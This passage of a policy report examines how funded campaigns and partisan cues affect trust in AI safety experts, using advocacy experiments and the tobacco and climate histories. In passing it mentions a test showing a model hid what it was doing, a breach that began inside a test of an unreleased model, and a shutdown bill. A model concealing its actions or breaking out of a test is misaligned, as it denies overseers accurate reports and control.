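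In a later experiment, *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), the same team found that the effect of advocacy depends on the subject. They surveyed 2,453 Americans about scientists who gave only information, proposed an uncontroversial solution or proposed a controversial one. In the corrected figures they published in 2019, a controversial proposal lowered a scientist's credibility by 0.38 on their scale when the subject was flu, raised it by 0.26 when the subject was severe weather, and made almost no difference when the subject was climate change. People's views of the scientist's motives, especially whether he wanted to serve the public, explained part of the effect.

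A Dutch experiment went further and found a benefit from advocacy. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave 996 people one of two versions of an article on replacing garden tiles with plants. In the advocating version, the professor told readers to get rid of their tiles, said he had removed his own, and admitted that the exact effect of climate policy was hard to calculate. Readers found him more credible overall than the neutral author, mainly because he seemed to care more about society. Few people feel strongly about garden tiles, though, and readers of the advocating version were no more likely to feel called to action.

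Applied to AI, these results suggest that an evaluator risks little credibility by supporting public safety plans or incident reports, as California's SB 53 requires. Calling for a freeze on AI development or on data centres may be riskier, like calling for nuclear plants. Protest may damage credibility more. In *Navigating the Credibility Risks of Environmental Scientists’ Activism*, 491 people saw a climate scientist who took part in conventional activism as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who only explained science to the public, but they found him no less persuasive. In a second experiment with 636 people, a scientist who broke the law in protest also damaged trust in his whole field.

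Taking sides in an election did far more harm. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) studied the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden. In the summer of 2021 he recruited 4,260 Americans online. He showed half a summary of the endorsement and the other half an announcement about the journal's new design, then analysed the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

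Among Trump supporters, reading about *Nature*'s endorsement reduced trust that the journal was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 on the first question and did not clearly change on the second. Zhang also offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. Trump supporters who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article 37 percent of the time, and the rate was about 14 points lower among those who had. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

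Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 standard deviations on knowledge and 0.16 on impartiality, between a seventh and a quarter of the harm to *Nature* itself. So people do judge scientists partly as a group, but much less than the senator in the model of suspicion did. Zhang warns that the spread of distrust to other scientists may be particular to a journal as famous as *Nature*, which people may see as representing science as a whole. Trump's allies may see Amodei as representing AI safety in a similar way.

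Zhang then tried a different subject. He told participants that *Nature* had reported that 97 percent of climate scientists believe humans are changing the climate, and reminded those in the endorsement group of the journal's support for Biden. Their belief in climate change hardly changed. Most Americans made up their minds about climate change long ago, whereas almost nobody had heard of Dr. Martinez's foot powder. An attack on an AI evaluator is therefore likely to do more harm to new and technical findings, such as a test showing that a model hid what it was doing, than to a fear of AI that people already have.

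Simon Donner, a climate scientist, describes advocacy as a continuum from reporting facts to urging political tactics, with the risk to credibility rising as scientists move toward tactics. This explains why Kotcher's results differed so much from Zhang's, since endorsing a candidate is a tactic and limiting coal emissions is a policy. In the release *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Donner warned scientists not to treat Kotcher's findings as permission to say anything they like.

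Some AI safety experts have moved far along that continuum by donating to super PACs. Public First's support for candidates in both parties might soften the reaction, but Zhang's experiment didn't test an organisation that backs both. An evaluator who wants Republican lawmakers to read her reports would be wise not to donate to campaigns. She would give up little, since *Nature*'s endorsement had little effect on participants' views of the candidates.

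### Warning people in advance

If attacks do the most harm to people who aren't expecting them, experts could warn people first. Psychologists call this inoculation. They tell people that someone will try to mislead them, show them a weak example of the misleading argument, and explain what is wrong with it, so that the full argument has less effect later.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, tried this with more than 2,000 Americans, who estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Telling them that the figure is 97 percent raised their estimates by about 20 points. Showing them a petition against the consensus, supposedly from over 31,000 American scientists, lowered their estimates by about 9. People who saw the 97 percent figure and then the petition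 ended up about where they had started.

A brief warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics preserved about a third of the 20-point gain. A longer warning explained that some of the petition's signatures were fake and that very few signers had any background in climate science, and it preserved about two-thirds. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* notes that the warnings worked for both Democrats and Republicans.

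*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, by John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, reports similar results from two experiments with about 700 and 400 Americans. News coverage that gave contrarians equal time with climate scientists lowered people's estimates of how much scientists agreed, especially among strong supporters of free markets. A misleading petition like the one van der Linden used made free-market supporters less likely to accept climate change. Explaining the trick beforehand largely removed the harm. In the second experiment, the warning described tobacco advertising's use of fake experts without mentioning climate change, which suggests that a warning need not anticipate the exact attack.

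In both studies, the warning protected a message about consensus, and AI safety experts have no equivalent of the 97 percent. The review *Counteracting climate denial* cites an argument that part of the success these studies credit to inoculation may come from stating the consensus. It also notes that researchers usually test people straight after the warning. In one climate study the protection was still complete a week later, but a week is short compared with a campaign that has run since 2025. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* reports that several recent studies complicate earlier findings that the protection is fairly stable.

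These studies also concerned false or misleading information. A warning that explains fake signatures works because the signatures are fake. Experts can't honestly call "the safety groups share a few rich donors" a trick, because it is true, but they could teach people that a shared donor doesn't show that a test result is wrong. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos on five manipulation techniques, one of which is attacking the person instead of the argument. The videos used harmless, invented examples to avoid looking partisan, which an expert defending herself against Trump's allies couldn't do.

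The effect of a correction can also depend on who makes it. *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied less on false information when the correction came from a highly credible source, but only if they had been warned beforehand. So an expert under attack may be the wrong person to respond. Someone outside the safety movement whom the audience already trusts would do better, preferably after others have prepared people for the attack.

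Opponents can use inoculation as well. When Sacks told his followers in November 2025 that rich donors were paying to frighten them, he was warning them about a message that many hadn't yet heard. When Coxon resigned ten months later, those who believed Sacks already had a reason to dismiss Coxon. In Barnes and colleagues' experiment, the attack always came after the claim. An attack that comes first could do more harm, and an inexpensive experiment could test this.

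### What has been tested on AI

Recent experiments on AI have mostly varied the message, not the messenger's reputation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children were the most likely to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. An expert who warns of extinction may therefore fail to persuade even people who don't doubt her honesty, and blaming the "doomer" campaign for that failure would overstate its power.

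Engagious (2026), a research firm, ran focus groups in August 2026 in which participants also turned dials to show their reactions to a script. The firm had planned to move from everyday worries about AI to catastrophe, but found that it also needed a real example of harm before catastrophe seemed plausible, so it used the Hugging Face breach. This fits the idea that events can persuade people who no longer respond to warnings. But the firm didn't randomly assign participants to hear about the breach, and it had also changed the script to admit that the risks sound like science fiction.

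Experts can also persuade people in person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 percent to 70 percent. Sixty percent of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject, as their starting estimate shows. Still, the newcomers were easy to persuade, so opponents who reach such people first can probably persuade them too.

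According to Meijuan Zhang's dataset for *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), 635 adults in a Chinese experiment in April 2026 read about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and rated how credible the information was. This is the nearest thing to a test of how the source affects credibility, but it doesn't show what happens when someone attacks one of the sources.

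There seems to be no published experiment on the "doomer" label, or on how people react when they learn that an AI company or a philanthropist pays an AI expert. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Participants would read an evaluator's report that a model had behaved dangerously in a test. One group would read that the evaluator had a flawless record, another that she had minor lapses, such as disclosing a grant late, and a third that she had made a serious error. Half of each group would then read an attack on her funding. Everyone would rate her honesty and competence and choose whether to receive her next report, as Zhang's participants chose whether to read *Nature*.

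These groups would separate the three versions of the ceiling claim. A flawless record would give an attacked evaluator no advantage over minor lapses only if the strong version were true, and the attack would do a flawless evaluator no harm only if the weak version were true. If removing minor lapses normally raised an evaluator's standing by 0.4 standard deviations, about 200 people in each of the six groups would usually be enough to detect an attack that eliminated the gain. For a gain of 0.2, the study would need about 800 in each group, or 4,800 in all, not many more than Zhang recruited.

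Extra groups could read the same report with the evaluator labeled a "doomer" or "effective altruist" but not otherwise criticized. Varying who reveals the grant would be just as useful. van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists lost trust when they sounded persuasive to people who expected them to inform, but not when they were open about their motives. If disclosure works the same way, an evaluator who names her funder on the first page would lose less trust than one whose funder is revealed by *The Dossier*.

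### From survey respondents to lawmakers

Even that experiment would measure only how ordinary people react to one attack on one day. Members of Congress have heard the attacks for more than a year, often from colleagues and donors, and may have met the experts themselves. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that relatively few surveys on AI have covered political elites, compared with the public and AI experts. The effect on lawmakers could be larger or smaller than the effect measured on the public.

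The effect estimated in one-off experiments could be too high because they make people pay attention to a single accusation and measure the result at once. The effects of attacks on experts may fade, as the effects of early campaign contact did in Kalla and Broockman's study. Repetition may also add little. In Zhang's study, Trump supporters who had expected *Nature* to endorse a candidate lost only a third to a half as much trust as those who hadn't expected it at all. Similarly, a congressman who has thought since 2025 that effective altruists run AI safety learns nothing from reading the same claim in another memo.

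A new experiment on a legislator could miss harm that has already been done. If researchers showed him an attack on the experts in 2026 and found no effect, he might have lost his trust in them a year earlier. A survey also measures what he thinks in private, while his vote depends partly on Leading the Future and the White House. He could rate an evaluator highly on a questionnaire and still decline to appear with her in public.

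A better experiment would measure what lawmakers do. A group of evaluators could offer a briefing to state legislators and name its funders in a randomly chosen half of the invitations. If one legislator in ten normally accepted and naming the funders cut that to one in twenty, about 430 invitations of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference, and the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. Everything in the invitations would be true, and the group would have to answer questions about its funders anyway.

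## What happened to tobacco and climate scientists under funded attack?

Tobacco and climate scientists faced paid opposition for decades, so their history shows better than one-off experiments can how long such opposition can keep experts' credibility low, and with which audiences.

### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of several large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Researchers had just shown that painting cigarette tar on mice gave them cancer, and studies of hospital patients had already linked smoking to lung cancer. The executives hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the firm planned for the companies to say that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer and to pay for more research, rather than try to prove that cigarettes were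 safe.

In January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund research on smoking and health. Their research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, had a respected geneticist as its scientific director and gave scientists about $300 million over four decades. Much of the work examined other possible causes of disease, such as heredity and stress. The industry could then point to serious researchers who were still investigating. In 1969, a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product".

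Tobacco companies targeted individual scientists when a finding threatened sales. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, studied the effects of smoking bans. Landman and Glantz (2009), in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, used the industry's own files to show that the companies lobbied Congress to end his federal grant and helped create a group that sued his university. Glantz was writing about attacks on himself, but the files are public and can be checked.

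In 1962 the Surgeon General, Luther Terry, began choosing a committee to review the evidence on smoking. He let the tobacco industry and the health charities strike names from the list of candidates, and half of the ten members he appointed were smokers. In January 1964 they concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Gallup had found in the 1950s that fewer than half of Americans believed this, and by 1969 about seven in ten did. The evidence also grew in those years, so the committee's report doesn't explain the whole rise. But public belief rose a long way while the industry was still paying to spread doubt, which is evidence against a fixed limit on how far careful experts can persuade the public.

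Regulation came much more slowly. After the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission planned to require health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. In 1965, Congress instead passed a law that required a mild warning on packets only, stopped the commission for several years from requiring one in advertisements, and barred states from adding their own. The industry had accepted a weak federal rule that blocked stronger ones, as AI companies now hope to do. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, about five years after Britain banned it on television. It didn't give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco until 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

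Doubt about the science can't explain all 45 years of delay. Senators and committee chairmen from tobacco-growing states would have fought regulation anyway, cigarettes brought in tax revenue, and in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the FDA's first attempt to regulate cigarettes. No one knows how much sooner Congress would have acted if the companies had told the truth in 1954.

Lawyers did more than scientists to end the campaign. In 1994 a former paralegal leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, including a 1963 document in which the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine was addictive. States sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others, admitted that smoking causes cancer and handed over documents. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, close the Council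 for Tobacco Research and open their files. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public.

The internal files changed how people saw the tobacco companies. Doctors and epidemiologists had been right about smoking since the 1950s, but behaving even better would not have given them the power to make the companies release those files.

### The money against climate science

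Some people worked on both campaigns. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped R. J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research, and he later chaired a think tank that disputed climate science. Oreskes and Conway use such links to argue that the strategy passed from one industry to the next.

In *Institutionalizing Delay*, the sociologist Robert Brulle (2014) examined the tax records of 91 think tanks, trade associations and advocacy groups that opposed action on climate change between 2003 and 2010. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year, of which he could trace about $64 million to foundations, most of them conservative. A growing share of the foundation money went through two funds, Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, that don't reveal where each gift came from.

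Many of these groups also work on taxes, schools or defence, so some newspapers were wrong to treat the $900 million as the budget for climate denial. Weiss-Blatt's billion dollars and the Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion for AI "doomers" could be misread in the same way. Brulle's figures also don't show what the money bought. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* tried to match his funding data to the claims that think tanks made, but gaps in the data left 14 observations.

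In *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), Justin Farrell, a sociologist then at Yale, mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organisations sceptical of climate change. He then gathered the organisations' 40,785 texts on the subject from 1993 to 2013, including press releases and conference transcripts. A computer program sorted the texts into topics by the words that tended to appear together, taking account of each text's year and whether the organisation had corporate funding.

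Organisations with corporate funding wrote about different things from those without it. Shelton (2015) reports in *Study looks at the role of corporate funding in climate change discussion* that the funded organisations increasingly wrote that the climate changes in natural cycles and that carbon dioxide has benefits. Farrell told Shelton that the funding had aligned the organisations' messages over time.

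That may be so, but a company could also have chosen to fund organisations that already wrote what it liked. Farrell didn't assign the money at random, and the method can't easily distinguish donors who shape a message from donors who choose one. It also doesn't measure how many people read the 40,785 texts.

### What lobbying did to the Waxman–Markey bill

The best estimate of an effect on law concerns the climate bill that Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey took through the House in June 2009. It would have capped American emissions and let companies trade permits to emit, cutting emissions to 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020. It died in the Senate in 2010.

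Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, explains how the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode worked out which companies stood to lose from a US climate bill without relying on the companies' own claims. They compared share prices with prices in an online prediction market, where people bet on whether the bill would pass and the price of a bet reflected how likely traders thought that was. For example, if a company's shares fell by 0.1 percent relative to the wider market whenever the bill's chances rose by five percentage points, certain passage would have cost the company about 2 percent of its value.

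The more companies stood to gain or lose, the more they spent on lobbying. The expected losers included Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford, and the expected winners included General Electric. Meng and Rode used these results in a model of companies competing to influence a law, and found that the losers' lobbying was more effective. *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago energy institute where Rode worked, reports that companies spent more than $700 million on lobbying and that the expected winners outspent the expected losers. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 percent to 42 percent.

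Lobbying therefore reduced the bill's chances by about a quarter. Multiplying the 13 lost percentage points by $467 billion, an estimate of the worldwide damage from the emissions the bill would have prevented, gives the $60 billion in the headline. But the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing without any lobbying. The method needs share prices, so it can't measure the stakes of private companies such as Koch Industries, whose owners were among the best-known funders of climate scepticism. It also doesn't measure what senators thought of climate scientists.

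Meng and Rode suggest giving more free permits to the companies that would lose most, so that those companies have less reason to fight. Wiener did something similar in California when he replaced SB 1047 with the milder SB 53.

### Did party leaders matter more than money?

In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula blame politicians more than oil companies for turning Republicans against climate science. They argue that many Republicans rejected it because they kept hearing Democrats champion it. Voters often judge an unfamiliar question by who is on each side, and a message from the other party's leaders is a cue to disagree.

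Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986. They also used a computer to count the messages from each party's leaders in news coverage, along with other possible influences. Messages from Democrats predicted changes in scepticism most consistently, and came before them. In a separate experiment with about 3,000 Americans, they varied the party cues participants saw to test whether the cues could change opinions.

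An essay in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* disputes the *Merchants of Doubt* account, arguing that there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign reached the public. The opposing view in that debate is that climate science makes dry reporting, while a confident denier can tell a good story without facing peer review.

Money and party cues can work together. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a cap on emissions. Around then Americans for Prosperity, a group backed by the Koch brothers, began asking candidates to sign a pledge against climate taxes, and scores of members of Congress signed it. A donor who persuades a few hundred politicians can rely on them to reach the public. Merkley and Stecula's news data would record those politicians' speeches as party cues. Merkley and Stecula's findings are still evidence against the idea that think-tank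 reports directly changed many voters' minds.

If Democratic praise lowers Republicans' belief in the science, a climate scientist who has done nothing wrong can lose standing because of who agrees with her. Merkley and Stecula think the best remedy is agreement among leaders of both parties, according to Big Think.

### Climategate

In November 2009 someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, in England, and put more than a thousand emails and other documents online. In the most famous email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in certain tree-ring records, which had stopped matching thermometer readings, and Jones had used thermometer data for the later years of a graph. Critics took the email as a confession that temperatures had been falling.

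Official reviews cleared Jones and his American colleague Michael Mann of dishonesty but did find faults. The British review led by Muir Russell said that the scientists hadn't been open enough, and criticised the graph because it came with no explanation of how Jones had joined the two kinds of data. Some emails discussed deleting messages that people might request under freedom of information law. Around the same time, readers found errors in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

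Opponents made far more of this than it deserved. Sceptical blogs spread the story first, and newspapers and television picked it up just before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists. Jones received death threats and later said he had contemplated suicide.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys of 2,164 Americans in the autumn of 2008 and another 1,001 about a month after the Climategate story reached the mainstream press. The table shows those results and the paper's figures for May 2011.

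| Share of Americans who | Autumn 2008 | Winter 2009–10 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Say humans mostly cause it | 57% | 47% | 47% |
| Are somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trust scientists on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Climategate can't explain the whole fall, because only 29 percent of Americans had heard of the emails and Gallup had already recorded a decline in concern the previous spring. Leiserowitz and colleagues list other likely causes: unemployment had risen from 6.6 to 10 percent, the news was covering climate change much less, and December had brought heavy snow.

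Those who did follow the story reacted along political lines. Fifty-three percent said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, with 80 percent of conservatives and 9 percent of liberals saying so. A strong belief in individual freedom over government action predicted the loss of trust even better than party or ideology. These results come from fewer than 300 people explaining their own change of mind, which people do badly. Some probably already distrusted climate scientists and were glad to have a reason.

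By May 2011, public trust in scientists on global warming had recovered only two of the nine points lost since 2008, a gain within the surveys' margin of error, although the main inquiries had finished the year before. Exonerations get less attention than accusations. Even at the low point, more people trusted scientists on the subject than trusted television weather reporters (56 percent), President Obama (51 percent) or the news media (36 percent).

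On this evidence, Climategate seems to fit the weak version of the ceiling claim better than the tobacco case does, because the scientists had real faults and their opponents made them more damaging. If the scientists had answered requests for data promptly and labelled the graph properly, the thief would have had less to publish. They could not have done much about the gap between 80 percent and 9 percent, since liberals read about the same emails and forgave them.

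### How much trust scientists lost, and with whom

Belief in climate change recovered while the opposition continued. In December 2018, with Trump in the White House, the same research programme at Yale and George Mason University found that 73 percent of Americans thought global warming was happening and 62 percent thought humans were mostly causing it, both higher than in 2008.

Trust in scientists in general is also high. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people, mostly in 2023, and found an average trust of 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country had low trust overall, and the United States was above average at 3.86. In October 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 76 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest.

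The losses are mostly among Republicans. In Pew's poll, 88 percent of Democrats had that confidence, compared with 66 percent of Republicans. Arguments over Covid-19 account for much of that gap, which was far smaller early in the pandemic. The gap on climate is older and wider. In a 2016 Pew poll, 70 percent of liberal Democrats and 15 percent of conservative Republicans trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change.

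Losing one party's support matters a great deal when a law needs votes from both. Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats during Obama's first term, and the Waxman–Markey bill still never came to a vote there. Congress didn't pass a major climate law until 2022, when Democrats passed one alone through a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote rule. The law relied on subsidies rather than limits on emissions, and Republicans cut back many of the subsidies in 2025. Merkley and Stecula, writing for the Breakthrough Institute, explain that Republicans in Congress can ignore national opinion on climate because most hold safe seats, so they rarely lose an election for voting against climate policy.

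Tobacco never divided the parties the way climate has, since both parties had smokers and members from tobacco states. Most of the public believed the doctors by 1969, but Congress took another 40 years to give the FDA power over tobacco. In both cases the opposition delayed laws for longer than it delayed public acceptance of the science. On climate, though, the two effects are hard to separate, because a Republican senator who calls climate scientists frauds may be repeating what his voters think.

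### What carries over to AI

The AI case differs from the tobacco and climate cases most in its evidence. By 1953 doctors could compare the smoking habits of lung cancer patients with those of other patients, and climate scientists had a long temperature record and a consensus of about 97 percent. AI safety experts have laboratory tests, the Hugging Face breach and a survey in which the median researcher put the chance of an extinction-level disaster at 5 percent. The tobacco companies had to pay for doubt because the evidence was against them. Nobody has to pay for much of the doubt about AI catastrophe, because people such as Narayanan sincerely hold it. Anyone who compares him to a tobacco industry scientist makes the same mistake as Sacks does about grants, and deserves to lose some credibility.

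The AI industry is also more divided than the tobacco companies were before Liggett defected, and Anthropic funds the side that wants stricter rules. That funding may help less than one would expect, since the companies that stood to gain from the Waxman–Markey climate bill outspent those that stood to lose but were less effective. A company that supports regulation also attracts suspicion. When Philip Morris backed the 2009 tobacco law, its rivals complained that the law would protect Marlboro's market lead.

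Rich donors also funded both sides of the climate debate. Matthew Nisbet (2011) estimated in *Climate Shift* that environmental groups took in about $1.7 billion in 2009, compared with about $0.9 billion for conservative think tanks and industry associations. Other researchers disputed how he counted, and much of that money had nothing to do with climate. Climate scientists did have wealthy allies, but the cap-and-trade bill failed anyway. Doctors who warned about smoking had fewer such allies, so tobacco companies had less room to attack their funding. AI safety experts are more like the climate scientists in this respect, though some of their allies own shares in AI companies.

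A court may have less to uncover about AI companies than about tobacco companies. The tobacco files were so damaging because they showed that executives privately believed what they publicly denied. Amodei and Altman say in public that their products could be dangerous. Documents could still show that a company hid a bad test result, and California's protection for whistleblowers makes it more likely that such documents would leak.

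*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by Governor Newsom's expert group, draws lessons from consumer products, including tobacco, and from the energy industry. It concludes that governments should use what companies know but have independent ways to check what companies claim, an approach it calls "trust but verify". It recommends protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report uses tobacco as evidence about what companies hide, which is sounder than using it as evidence that every critic of safety rules is paid by industry.

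Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders, Deborah Raji helped write and edit the report, and Bengio and Narayanan were among the reviewers of the March 2025 draft. Like Terry's committee, the group included people whom the other side could not easily dismiss. It asked for criticism of the draft and answered it in the final version in June. One objection to comparing AI with tobacco is that AI has many benefits, while cigarettes have almost none. Bommasani and colleagues allow for this by asking lawmakers to balance AI's benefits against its risks. They also state that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, which no honest panel could have said about cigarettes by 2009.

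Republicans have not yet rejected AI safety as they rejected climate policy. Fiefia won his primary in Utah, and Mast wrote the bill to review chip exports. But Trump already groups warnings about AI with climate change, and from January Democrats will run both houses of Congress and probably introduce most of the AI bills. If Merkley and Stecula are right, this could turn Republican voters against the safety experts even without more spending on influencers. Polls in 2027 that ask supporters of both parties whether they trust AI safety researchers would show whether Republicans are turning against them.

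## How much of the lost standing is due to the opponents?

Climate scientists know roughly how much trust they lost after Climategate because pollsters surveyed Americans about them before and after it. AI safety experts have no comparable polling. Nobody can say how much damage opponents did to their standing without first showing that it fell, and with some audiences that is hard to show.

### The public

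In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI. According to Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023), 72 percent wanted AI development to slow down and 8 percent wanted it to speed up. In October 2026, more than a year after Leading the Future launched, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

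The drop from 72 to 64 doesn't show that people became less worried, because the two polls used different questions and the first came from a group with an interest in the answer. Polls that repeat the same question are better evidence, and they show worry rising. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points in two years. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up 13 points since 2021, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025).

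The opponents' favourite argument, that the United States must stay ahead of China, has had mixed success. Fox asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of the 2,051 adults surveyed thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. CBS interviewed them on 16–18 September, just after Trump had called the warnings a hoax. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most wanted to slow it down. Many Americans evidently accept both the experts' main request and their opponents' main objection to it.

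None of this measures trust in the experts, and there seems to be no poll that does. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent said the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. Independent experts weren't among the answers Fox reported. Newsmax's *Voters Uneasy on AI, Distrust Both Parties* (2026) describes an NBC poll from March 2026 in which 20 percent of voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19 percent chose Democrats and 33 percent said neither party was doing a good job. Voters who trust neither party on AI might be willing to listen to experts, but a poll would be needed to find out.

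People can also fear AI for reasons the experts rarely talk about. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third is a lot for a risk that Trump calls a hoax, but about twice as many people worry about jobs.

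The clearest sign of damage is among Republicans. In 2023, about three in four voters in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In the October 2026 poll, 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to tell AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, by about three-quarters to half.

Part of this gap could come from the wording. "Could eventually" is easier to agree with than "high risk", and the parties might also have differed in 2023 if they had been asked about "high risk". If the gap opened after 2023, Trump's attacks are one explanation. Another is that Republicans tend to think better of whatever a Republican president promotes, whether or not he insults its critics.

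We can't tell from the midterms how much of the lost standing is due to the opponents, because voters had many other reasons to elect Democrats. CBS News (2026) put Trump's approval at 38 percent in its early exit polls, and voters named the economy as their most important issue. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most Republicans said they didn't want a data centre nearby but still voted for Republican candidates.

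### Congress before and after Coxon

Senate Democrats formed a working group on AI in 2023 and invited technology leaders to advise them. Three years later, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told reporters, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The experts had some access to Congress in those years, but it led to almost no legislation.

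Congress had begun to move on AI regulation before the summer of 2026. On 27 April Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Republican and a Democrat from California, introduced a bill that combined more than 20 earlier AI proposals. By June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and Democrats who wanted sweeping rules. The bill and the split both came before the Hugging Face breach, so they weren't reactions to it.

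OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Two days later Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident and fine a company $20 million a day for disobeying.

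Two days is a short time to write such a bill, so Lieu and Moran had probably been working on it already, and the incident probably gave them a good moment to introduce it. It isn't clear that the bill would have covered the breach. It deals with incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies offer to others, and the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

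Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September had a wider effect. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 percent. Fewer people repeated his statement that current models posed a relatively low risk.

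The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from AI companies' staff. Several who spoke up did not usually argue forcefully about AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote separately to Sam Altman. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Three House Democrats, Sam Liccardo, George Whitesides and Lori Trahan, signed a letter asking the Speaker to cancel the recess until Congress had passed AI measures, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*.

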